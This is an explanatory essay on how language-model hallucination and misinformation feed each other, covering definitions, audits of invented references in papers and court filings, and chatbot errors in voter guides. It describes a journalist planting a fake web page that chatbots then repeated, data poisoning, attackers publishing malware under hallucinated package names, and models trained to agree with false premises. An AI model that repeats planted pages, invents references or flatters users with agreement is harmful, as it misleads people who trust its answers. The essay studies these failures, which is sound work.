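# How Hallucination and Misinformation Cause Each Other in Large Language Models

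## What hallucination and misinformation mean, and how each could cause the other

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece of a word at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results run on such models. A *hallucination*, in the broadest sense, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Misinformation* is false or misleading content in circulation, whatever the intent behind it, and *disinformation* is misinformation that people spread to deceive. Since 2023 researchers have suggested that hallucination and misinformation cause each other, because people spread falsehoods that models invent and models pick up falsehoods already in circulation.

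Checking this requires knowing where a given false statement came from. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an answer claiming that the Eiffel Tower's construction drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. No such animal existed. The claim is a *fabrication*, a false statement that appears in no source the model had, whether in training or afterwards.

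Another of their examples credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb. Edison improved on existing designs, but many people have written that he invented it, and the model learned from their text. The model's claim is a *repetition*, a false statement that the model took from its training data, a retrieved page or the prompt.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) describes a user who says that Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model answers that the capital is "Freedstadt" and that the country has two million inhabitants. The city and the population are *elaborations*, new false details that a model adds to a falsehood someone gave it.

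Whether a model fabricates, repeats or elaborates on a false claim matters to any argument about cause. Fabrication introduces a new false claim. Repetition adds another copy of an existing one, though the copy may reach new readers and sound more authoritative than the original. Elaboration can make an existing claim look better supported than it was.

### Where a model's statements come from

Training starts with a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next piece of text, and the training software compares the prediction with what the writer wrote, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the next prediction is slightly closer. Over billions of passages, the model picks up grammar, a great many facts and some ability to reason. But training doesn't check whether the text is true. If thousands of pages credit Edison with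 inventing the light bulb, "Edison" counts as the right prediction even though the claim is false. A false claim that a model learns to repeat because many people write it is called an *imitative falsehood*.

Models also get facts wrong when people seldom write about them, because the training text contains too little for the model to learn from. For example, the inherited disease phenylketonuria comes from mutations in a gene called PAH, but Huang and colleagues show a model giving the plausible but wrong answer that the haemoglobin gene is to blame. Studies reviewed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggest that missing knowledge is only part of the explanation, and that models also fail to retrieve or apply knowledge they do have.

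Developers then train the model further, on example instructions with good responses and on people's rankings of its own responses. According to Huang and colleagues, both stages can make hallucination worse. The examples usually contain an answer, so the model gets little practice at *abstention*, which means saying "I don't know" or refusing to answer. People who rank responses sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, which rewards the model for agreeing with a false claim in the question. Someone can also sabotage a model through *data poisoning*, which means deliberately placing false or harmful text in its training data.

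A model's parameters don't change after training, so newer information has to come through the *context*, which is everything the model reads when it answers: the prompt, the conversation so far and any retrieved pages. *Retrieval* fetches documents for the model to use, often by web search. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, described retrieval as a remedy for hallucination because they attributed much of the problem to missing up-to-date or specialised knowledge. Retrieval can supply that knowledge, but it also brings in whatever else is on the page, including any false claims.

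The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he posted an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, cited an invented contest in South Dakota, and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to people who asked. Training a new model takes far longer than a day, so the systems almost certainly retrieved the claim from the web. The subject was also close to a perfect *data void*, a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. Fact-checkers had never had a reason to write about it. Gizmodo later found that the answers had changed, and that Google's summary, after some prodding, referred to a "misinformation case".

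Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, treats this as a new problem, separate from chatbots making things up. Whether it is separate depends on the definition of hallucination. His ranking is a good test because the model accurately copied a false answer.

### Three meanings of hallucination

The word "hallucination" came into the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the article does not support, even if it is true. They distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which a reader cannot check against it. In this first meaning, a hallucination is unfaithful to a source, so Germain's ranking is not one, because the answer put him first just as his page did.

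Chatbots often answer without being given a document, and it is then unclear what counts as the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, treats the training data as the source. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers "Tokyo". That answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. An enthusiastic description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, does count as one.

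Their reasons are practical. Judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and open to dispute, while consistency can be checked against material the model was given. The remedies also differ, since a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, without learning any new facts. The drawback is that the definition excludes imitative falsehoods. Outsiders can also rarely see the training data, so the benchmark has to assume that models have learned from Wikipedia. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further and counts even a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it.

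The second meaning is falsehood about the world. Huang and colleagues use *factuality hallucination* for statements that conflict with real-world facts or that nobody can verify, and treat unfaithfulness to the context as a separate category. By this definition, Germain's ranking is a factuality hallucination. They classify claims regardless of origin, so the ranking would probably fall under "factual fabrication", their subcategory for claims about things that do not exist, even though the model fabricated nothing.

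*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) also measures answers against established knowledge, but sorts the errors by origin. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data and the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the training data contained the incorrect fact, or the model took a fact out of context. In a Type C error, which comes closest to fabrication, the data contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one. Ravichander and colleagues therefore count a falsehood copied from training data as a hallucination, while Bang and colleagues do not.

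The sorting showed that when models wrote code that called nonexistent software packages, the package names often appeared verbatim in the training text, so the models were repeating those names rather than inventing them. For summaries, however, Ravichander and colleagues check the output only against the document being summarized. Germain's claim would therefore count as a hallucination if a model had learned it in training, but as a faithful summary if a user had pasted in his page and asked for one.

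In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) defend a third meaning of hallucination, confident error. A wrong guess that opens with "I am not sure" does not count, because it warns the reader. They divide confident errors by whether any rewording of the question produces the correct answer. By Germain's account, the chatbots gave his ranking with complete assurance, so it counts as a hallucination under this definition. But neither test shows where an error came from, so a copied falsehood can get the same label as an invented one.

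None of the three meanings has become standard. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. In 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* keeps the division into factuality and faithfulness, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* separates hallucination from factuality, as Bang and colleagues recommend.

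Liu and colleagues argue that the rival definitions share one structure and differ only in what they plug into it. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address answers that he is fictional and has none. A researcher on summaries would call that a hallucination, and a researcher on factual questions would call it correct. To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues require an evaluator to state three things: a reference world *W*, which fixes what counts as true; a view, meaning the part of that world the model could see; and a conflict policy *P*, which decides which source wins when two disagree. Let *C*(*y*) be the set of claims in an answer *y* to an input *x*. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if

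there is a claim *c* in *C*(*y*) for which *T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false,

where *T* assigns each claim the value true, false or unknown. If *W* consists of the retrieved pages, Germain's ranking passes. If *W* is the record of contests that people have actually held, it fails. The formula does not tell anyone which world to choose, but it does show that the researchers disagree about the yardstick and not about what the model did.

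The broad sense of hallucination works best for tracing causes. It covers every false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The terms fabrication, repetition and elaboration then distinguish these statements by origin.

### Is hallucination a kind of misinformation?

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) classifies the misinformation that models produce by type (such as fake news, rumours or conspiracy theories), domain, source, intent and kind of error. It lists three sources, of which only hallucination is unintentional. For example, an ordinary user types "Please write a piece of news" and gets a story with false dates, names and quotations. In *arbitrary generation*, a malicious user simply asks for misinformation. In *controllable generation*, the user supplies a text for the model to paraphrase, rewrite, expand or distort. The model fabricates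 when it answers the news request, repeats when it paraphrases a false passage, and elaborates when it expands a misleading sentence into an article.

Chen and Shu tried each method 100 times on the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It refused 95% of the plain requests for misinformation and none of the plain requests for news. Ten people then judged whether news items were factual. They spotted 9.6% of the hallucinated stories, compared with 40.7% of the false stories written by humans. That gap is hard to interpret because the two sets of stories covered different events, readers have little chance of catching a wrong date in an unremarkable report, and a model asked for "a piece of news" without a named event practically has to invent one.

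Germain's ranking doesn't clearly fit this scheme. Chen and Shu define hallucination by its cause, as nonfactual content that arises from the way models generate text and from their lack of up-to-date information. The hot-dog answer came instead from a recent web page that Germain supplied. He intended to produce misinformation, but he used a web page rather than a prompt, and the people who asked the question had no such intent.

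Huang and colleagues describe the opposite direction, listing misinformation in the training data as one of many causes of hallucination, along with gaps in the data, flaws in later training and the randomness with which models pick words. Germain's case fits this direction well, except that the misinformation was on a retrieved page rather than in the training data. In *REFLEX*, a paper on automated fact-checking, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) cite Chen and Shu for one direction and Huang and colleagues for the other, and conclude that hallucination and misinformation have a "bidirectional relationship". They offer no evidence beyond the two citations. Their definitions are also inconsistent, since they describe misinformation as something people create deliberately, which would exclude hallucinations, but then list hallucinations as one of its sources.

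Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, seems to treat hallucinations as misinformation that arises without belief or intent. The commentary defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, which covers false output whatever produced it, and calls hallucinations "a distinct form of misinformation". The conclusion contradicts this by calling them "technically and conceptually different from misinformation". However, a heading midway through contrasts them with *human* misinformation, which suggests that the conclusion means human misinformation too. Shao's concern is that many existing countermeasures assume a communicator with beliefs and intentions.

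Shao uses a supply and demand framework from communication research to organise the problem. Supply covers how the falsehoods arise, through gaps in human knowledge, reliable data that never reached the model, opaque training and weak checking of outputs. Demand covers how individuals, groups and institutions receive them. The framework can account for copied errors, but Shao's opening example fits poorly with the claim that hallucinations have no human author. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact. This was a case of repeating a person's invention, much like Germain's ranking, which by Shao's standards would be both a hallucination and misinformation. The bee story was meant as a joke and Germain was laying a trap, but the results were of the same kind, which is a good reason to leave intent out of the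 definition of misinformation.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, relies less on such distinctions. Its *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines misinformation as any false or misleading output that looks credible, and lists hallucination as one of the major causes, along with training-data bias and incomplete information. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) also classifies hallucination under misinformation. This makes sense for a company that runs a chatbot, because a customer who is misled has no reason to care how the error arose. OWASP cites the case of Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave a traveller wrong information. Germain's ranking would be misinformation under OWASP's definition but not hallucination, because OWASP uses that word only for fabricated content. OWASP's short list of other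 causes does not mention false web pages.

*Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026) distinguishes three ways that models produce health misinformation. They hallucinate, they amplify existing false narratives by repeating and elaborating on them, and they are vulnerable to deliberate attack through poisoned data or misleading prompts. A planted web page that reaches a model through search comes closest to a deliberate attack.

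Some of these definitions settle the causal questions in advance. If every hallucination is misinformation by definition, then hallucination necessarily adds to misinformation, and no study could show otherwise. If a statement with support in the training data cannot be a hallucination, then a model that repeats misinformation from its training data has not hallucinated. Under that definition, misinformation in the training data could cause hallucination only in the way Bang and colleagues allow for, when contradictory data lead to an answer that matches none of the data. The causal claims can be tested only if the two words refer to different things, with hallucination describing how a model produces a statement and misinformation describing whether the statement circulates in the world. In this usage, a false answer that one person reads in a private chat and forgets is only a hallucination,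 while the same answer at the top of a search page is also misinformation.

### Six routes

Hallucination could add to misinformation through the public record or through what readers believe. Misinformation could make models produce more false statements through training data, web pages or prompts. A sixth route leads from one model's output to later models.

| Route | How a falsehood travels | What would show it |
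|---|---|---|
| Output to public record | Someone publishes a model's false statement, for instance in a journal article or a court filing | The statement appears in the record and did not exist before |
| Output to reader's belief | A reader accepts a false answer | Readers who saw the answer believe it more often than similar readers who did not |
| Training data to output | A model learns a false claim from its training text, by accident or through data poisoning | Adding or removing the false text changes what the model produces |
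| Web page to output | Retrieval brings a false page into the context | The false answer appears after the page does and matches it |
| Prompt to output | The question itself contains a falsehood | Answers improve when the falsehood is gone and all else stays the same |
| Output back to later models | A later model trains on the output or reads it on the web | A particular falsehood, or a general loss of accuracy, passes from one model to the next |

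OWASP warns of overreliance, where users trust a model's answer without checking it. Shao suspects that fluent, authoritative prose makes hallucinations persuasive, but adds that this still needs empirical testing.

A hallucination can also change the public record without anyone quoting a chatbot. OWASP describes attackers who look for package names that coding assistants often invent, then publish malicious software under those names. The next developer who follows the assistant's suggestion installs the malicious package.

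Hallucination and misinformation can each cause the other without forming a loop. A loop forms only when a model fabricates a claim, someone publishes it, and a later model takes in that same claim and produces it again. If later models only repeat the claim, the number of copies grows but the number of distinct falsehoods stays the same. If they elaborate on it, both grow. The loop can still die out if each published falsehood leads, on average, to fewer than one more.

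## Invented references in the research literature

The best measurements of how often models' false statements enter the public record come from the reference lists of research papers. Most claims in a paper take an expert to judge, but a reader can check whether a cited work exists by searching large public catalogues, which list most existing works.

Invented references usually look real. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine one that credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments. All three are real researchers who have published together, and Schleider has studied such treatments. The volume and page numbers are plausible for the journal. The DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers give each article, starts like the journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere.

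Models also fabricate references when given accurate information. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its authors had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the catalogue numbers of biomedical papers, into formatted references, and had not checked the output. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that most of the dozen or more resulting references appear in no public database. Assuming the authors typed the right numbers, the false references came entirely from the model.

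### Counting by subtraction

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers are preprints, posted online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To cover peer-reviewed journals, the team added a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

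A reference that software cannot find is not necessarily invented. It may cite a small journal that no catalogue covers, or contain a typing error, or the software may have mistaken the journal's name for the title. So Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide which individual references were false. They estimated how much the share of unfindable references had grown since people began writing with language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe the steps:

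1. Software splits each reference into title, authors, journal and year. The team drops the 18.2% of references that give no title.
2. A search engine looks for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two open catalogues of research. Small differences don't matter. A title matches if it is within three typed characters of a catalogued one, if the longer of the two begins or ends with the shorter, or if they differ by no more than a tenth of their combined length. About 95% of references match at this stage.
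3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removes news articles, government reports and other non-academic sources from the remainder, and re-reads titles that the software garbled. After a second search, 1.54% of references are still missing.
4. The team looks these up in Google Scholar, a much larger search engine for research. They accept a reference as real if Google Scholar has the paper itself, or if at least three other records mention it.
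5. They subtract the rate of missing references in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, from the rate in each later month.

Suppose a preprint server's papers contained 10,000 references in November 2022, and 30 of them, or 0.3%, matched no known publication. Hardly anyone was writing papers with a chatbot yet, so 0.3% is the normal rate of failures from misprints, obscure journals and software errors. Three years later, the server handles 20,000 references a month and 140 of them, or 0.7%, match no known publication. The rate has risen by 0.4 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 80 invented references out of 20,000. Subtracting 30 from 140 would give 110, which wrongly counts 30 ordinary failures as invented, because the expected number of ordinary failures doubled to 60 when the number of references doubled.

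In symbols, the estimated number of invented references in month *t* is

*N*<sub>*t*</sub> = *R*<sub>*t*</sub> × (*u*<sub>*t*</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>),

where *R*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of references that month, *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share that match nothing, and *u*<sub>0</sub> is that share in November 2022. The real calculation is a regression that also holds constant which journals and conferences people cite, because some are always harder to find than others.

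In the example, 80 of the 140 missing references are invented, or 57%, but nobody knows which 80. Zhao and colleagues tested the method by comparing percentages like this with the results of a manual search. Eight students searched by hand, without language models, for 100 missing references from each of the four collections. In every collection, the predicted share of nonexistent works fell within the margin of error of what the students found. With only 100 references per collection, that margin is wide, about ten points either way, but the test would have exposed an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two or three.

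### How many there are, and who catches them

In August 2025, invented references made up 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, which could fairly be rounded to about 150,000 because the data stop in August and the last four months are projected from an exponential curve. The PubMed Central figure, which accounts for well over half of the August total, is also scaled up from a 10% sample.

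Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.1. This suggests many authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them all, more than a few wholly fake papers. These authors also tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last author of a paper with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last author of a comparable paper.

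Subfields of arXiv with more AI-written prose tend to have more missing references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. None of this proves that models wrote the references, because careless authors might both use chatbots and copy references badly. But carelessness would not explain why the rate of missing references was stable until late 2022 and then climbed, unless authors suddenly became more careless for some other reason.

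Zhao and colleagues also studied whether arXiv's screening stops invented references. Moderators there screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. Among the 30,981 manuscripts they rejected between January 2022 and August 2025, the rate of invented references reached 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still got past the moderators.

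Journals also seem to seldom correct invented references in the papers they publish. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with missing references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The sample contains only papers that journals accepted, so this figure isn't the chance that an invented reference gets past a journal. Editors do reject papers for fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 for this reason. Grounded AI, which sells reference checks to publishers, flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. So journals probably keep out many papers with invented references.

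### Is the estimate too low or too high?

Zhao and colleagues think their figure is very likely a lower bound. They check only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as real, and they leave out references without titles. The rule in step 4 also accepts any invented work that three other records mention, so the most widely repeated inventions are not counted. The four collections also hold only part of the research literature.

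In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) shows that a title check can miss invented references. He examined 50 survey papers about language models and found nine references that each combined parts of real works into a work that doesn't exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, under its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number seems to confirm the reference. If the extra words came at the end of the title, step 2 would accept it too, because the false title would begin with the true one.

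Other errors push the estimate up. Some references that match nothing are damaged versions of real ones. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited him for a Nature paper he didn't recognise, with a title resembling that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. One of the dental paper's authors blamed a chatbot's suggestion. The citation was false in several details, but it was based on a real work. Anything else that made references harder to find after 2022 would also inflate the excess, such as more frequent citation of very recent work that the catalogues did not yet list. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of bogus papers, may also have invented some references without using a model.

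Software errors can inflate counts of invented references, as they did in İlter's first attempt. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the references in his 50 papers could not be traced to anything. In November he replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 references out of 9,012. His software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look invented. He traced 731 of the 939 supposedly invented references back to the papers' own reference lists, and none of the 731 was fabricated.

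The same thing could not easily have happened to Zhao and colleagues. If their software misreads a constant share of references, it does so in November 2022 as well, and subtracting that baseline removes the error. They also read the original source files for about 60% of the arXiv papers. Anything that inflated the estimate would have to have grown since 2022, and the students' hand search should have caught a large effect. The reasons for an undercount apply every month, so "lower bound" is probably the right description.

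### Two audits that count something else

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported in a letter in The Lancet that one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team checked the 97.1 million references that carried an identifier in 2.5 million open-access papers from PubMed Central. Software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the citation. When the two did not match, it searched four databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated if none contained it. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers and estimated that 91% of such classifications were correct.

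The one-in-277 figure is a share of papers, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is a share of references. Both teams studied PubMed Central, so their results can be converted to the same units. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample average about 51 references, so their rate comes to more than ten invented references per hundred papers, even after allowing for the references they excluded. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per hundred papers at the end of 2025, so Zhao and colleagues' estimate is more than twenty times as high.

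Most of that gap probably comes from the identifiers. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so a fake reference can enter the Lancet count only if it carries a made-up identifier or one that belongs to another paper. The team left out some 28 million references without identifiers, where one would expect most of the fakes to be. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of its verdicts were right but not how many fabrications it missed. The Lancet figures are therefore better evidence that fake references are increasing than of how many there are.

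Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that, by February, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the articles found to contain fabricated references. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, calls the analysis "simplistic" because it treats a passing mention like a reference on which the conclusions depend. The distinction matters most for reviews, which summarise other work and had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

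Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, audited papers from the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted a reference as hallucinated if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, but ignored wrong years and venues. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two such references. Zhao and colleagues would not count a real title with the wrong authors as hallucinated, so the two teams are counting different things.

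| Audit | Literature | What counts as invented | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | A title that matches nothing, beyond the November 2022 rate | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access papers in PubMed Central | An identifier that doesn't fit the reference, and a title in none of four databases | 1 in 277 papers has at least one, early 2026 |
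| Russinovich and colleagues | Four computer science conferences | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 1 in 20 papers has at least two at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 |

The counts differ even for a single conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection software, examined more than 4,000 NeurIPS papers from 2025 and found hallucinated references in at least 53, according to Fortune (2026). A rate of one in twenty would be about 200 papers, counting only those with two or more references that meet the wider definition. That definition could account for much of the difference, and GPTZero's number is a minimum.

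False alarms could account for some of it too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references that had been verified by hand. RefChecker, the tool built by Russinovich and colleagues, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Russinovich and colleagues sent unresolved references through a further web search, which should remove many false alarms. But when fewer than one reference in a hundred is invented, a tool that wrongly flags one real reference in a hundred produces at least as many false alarms as correct flags. An automatic count therefore needs a baseline to subtract or a person to check it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) shows the value of human checking. It reports that most suspicious references in computing education papers turned out to be ordinary errors or valid variants,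 and that 30, in 14 papers, were hallucinated.

Naddaf and Quill count publications that contain at least one reference to a work that doesn't seem to exist. Nature's reporters had software rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were, then checked the top 100 by hand and found 65 with such a reference. If the rate of 65 in roughly 4,000 holds for all of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 contain one. This estimate counts publications across all of research, while the 146,932 figure counts references in four collections, so their closeness is a coincidence.

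### How a work that does not exist gets a record

Someone who doubts a reference will probably look it up, and may find it even if the cited work doesn't exist. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by Aaron Tay (2025), a librarian in Singapore, explains how this happens. Tay calls any citation to a nonexistent work a *ghost reference*, whoever made it up.

Google Scholar reads the reference list of every paper it indexes and tries to link each entry to a paper it already has. When it finds no match, it may create a bare record from the reference, marked "[CITATION]", with a title and perhaps authors and a year but no abstract and usually no link. These records are useful for real works that Google Scholar has not indexed, such as print-only books. But a ghost reference can also get one, which then accumulates citations like any other record. Tay suspects that several papers have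 to cite a work before Google Scholar creates a record for it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such records.

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a ghost reference that had 43 citations. It answered confidently that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page, which was actually another article citing the same ghost reference. As with Germain's hot-dog ranking, the model was repeating a page it had retrieved. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but its answers changed with the wording of the question.

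Zhao and colleagues found that works listed in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them have become steadily more common since 2024 in all four collections. Many of these will be real works that Google Scholar has not indexed, but that doesn't obviously explain such a rapid increase. Zhao and colleagues worry that invented references will gradually contaminate the databases people use to catch them, and that later models will learn from papers containing them. There is already some sign that papers are copying fake references from one another. HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that other work already cites some of the 18 fake references found in one paper.

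Even a paper with a working DOI can be fake. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, lets people upload documents and gives each one a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found 1,655 records there attributed to two journals that don't exist. The most frequent author is "Elena Vasquez", with 77 papers. One 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude gave that name about two-thirds of the time when asked to make up an expert. The records list publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but nearly all of the DOIs date from March and April 2026, so somebody deliberately backdated them. A reference to one of these papers would pass most automatic checks because its DOI would work and its title would match.

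### Ghost references before ChatGPT

Tay mainly argues that language models did not create this problem. Some of the papers that cite his example, a nonexistent paper with 43 citations, are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People misremember titles, merge two papers into one and copy references from other people's lists without opening the papers. A typing error in one influential reference list can spread this way for years. He cites a 2003 estimate that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it.

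The dates are weak evidence, as Tay partly concedes. The citing papers come from poor sources, and the Zenodo records show that people backdate AI-written papers. The case for human copying is stronger, as is a related caution from Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), they found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at language-processing conferences and warned that some of the errors may come from secondary sources rather than models.

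People also produce ghost references, so not every nonexistent reference can be treated as a hallucination. Zhao and colleagues account for this by subtracting a 2022 baseline, which includes whatever ghost references people were already producing. Tay wrote in 2025 that nobody had good data on how much AI had raised the rate of ghost references. The excess over the 2022 baseline is an estimate of that increase.

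Copying is harder to account for. If a chatbot invents a reference in one paper and two later authors copy it by hand, all three citations count toward the excess, although the model fabricated the reference only once. However, Zhao and colleagues treat any reference with three or more mentions in Google Scholar as real, which removes most invented references that have spread widely. Most of the remaining references have almost no other citations, so they are more likely to be new fabrications than copies.

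Tay also argues that the choice of tool matters. In a later test, Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools for academic papers, and found that all were real, though some had a wrong year or a garbled title. These tools search a catalogue first and have the language model cite each source by a tag. Ordinary code then checks the tag and fills in the title and authors, so the model never writes a reference itself. The model can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it, which none of the three audits would detect.

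### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have also filed documents citing cases that a model invented. The opposing lawyer gains by showing that a precedent doesn't exist, and the judge may look it up before relying on it, whereas few readers of a surgery paper have any reason to check a given reference. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 New York Times report in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a large law firm, said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in one of its filings. Tallies of such incidents include only filings in which somebody noticed the errors and omit the number of filings that went unchecked, so no one can turn them into a rate to compare with one paper in 277. Zhao and colleagues expect hallucinations to be more common in legal filings than in science, and harder to detect, because law lacks comparable systems for checking. That seems doubtful for case citations, which a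 lawyer can look up much as a scientist looks up a paper, but more plausible for false claims about what a real case decided.

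## Wrong chatbot answers to voters, and whether readers believe them

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides, which list the races and candidates on the ballot at a given address. Its reporters reviewed about 3,000 of them. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) summarised the findings for the technology site Futurism and reported "a nearly 48-percent error rate".

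The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, they got it wrong 22% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, about 48 gave no district, 11 gave a wrong one and 41 gave the right one. Failing to name a district is unhelpful but doesn't misinform anyone, so the rate of false answers to this question was about 11%.

The guides also contained errors about races and candidates. ChatGPT told a Missouri resident about a Senate seat that was not up for election. A guide for a Wyoming resident listed politicians in municipal races as candidates for federal office. Wilkins reports that the false information usually traced back to AI-generated websites. If these two errors came from such sites, the chatbots were repeating claims that an earlier model had probably fabricated. But he doesn't trace either error, and the Missouri one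 could as easily have come from a page about a previous election.

### Results for each model

Wilkins gives only pooled figures. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models separately for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as whether a voter there can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on disputed or false claims. They asked every model each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, and collected 2,400 answers.

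For the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled a complete answer to each from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems in each response, and seven analysts sorted the responses into four groups: accurate and complete; correct at the core but missing something, such as a deadline, that might make a person lose their vote; outdated; and wrong in some other way.

| Model (free version, June 2026) | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
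|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Gaps of a few points in this table mean little, because each model answered each question only once per language. The researchers also had to collect Meta's answers by hand but queried the other models through a programming interface, which can behave differently from the consumer apps.

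Across all six models, 16% of the English answers were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. So about one English answer in eight contained a false statement. In Spanish it was closer to one in six, although the Spanish answers were worse mainly because they left out more information. These rates are probably higher than a national average would be, because the researchers chose states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits.

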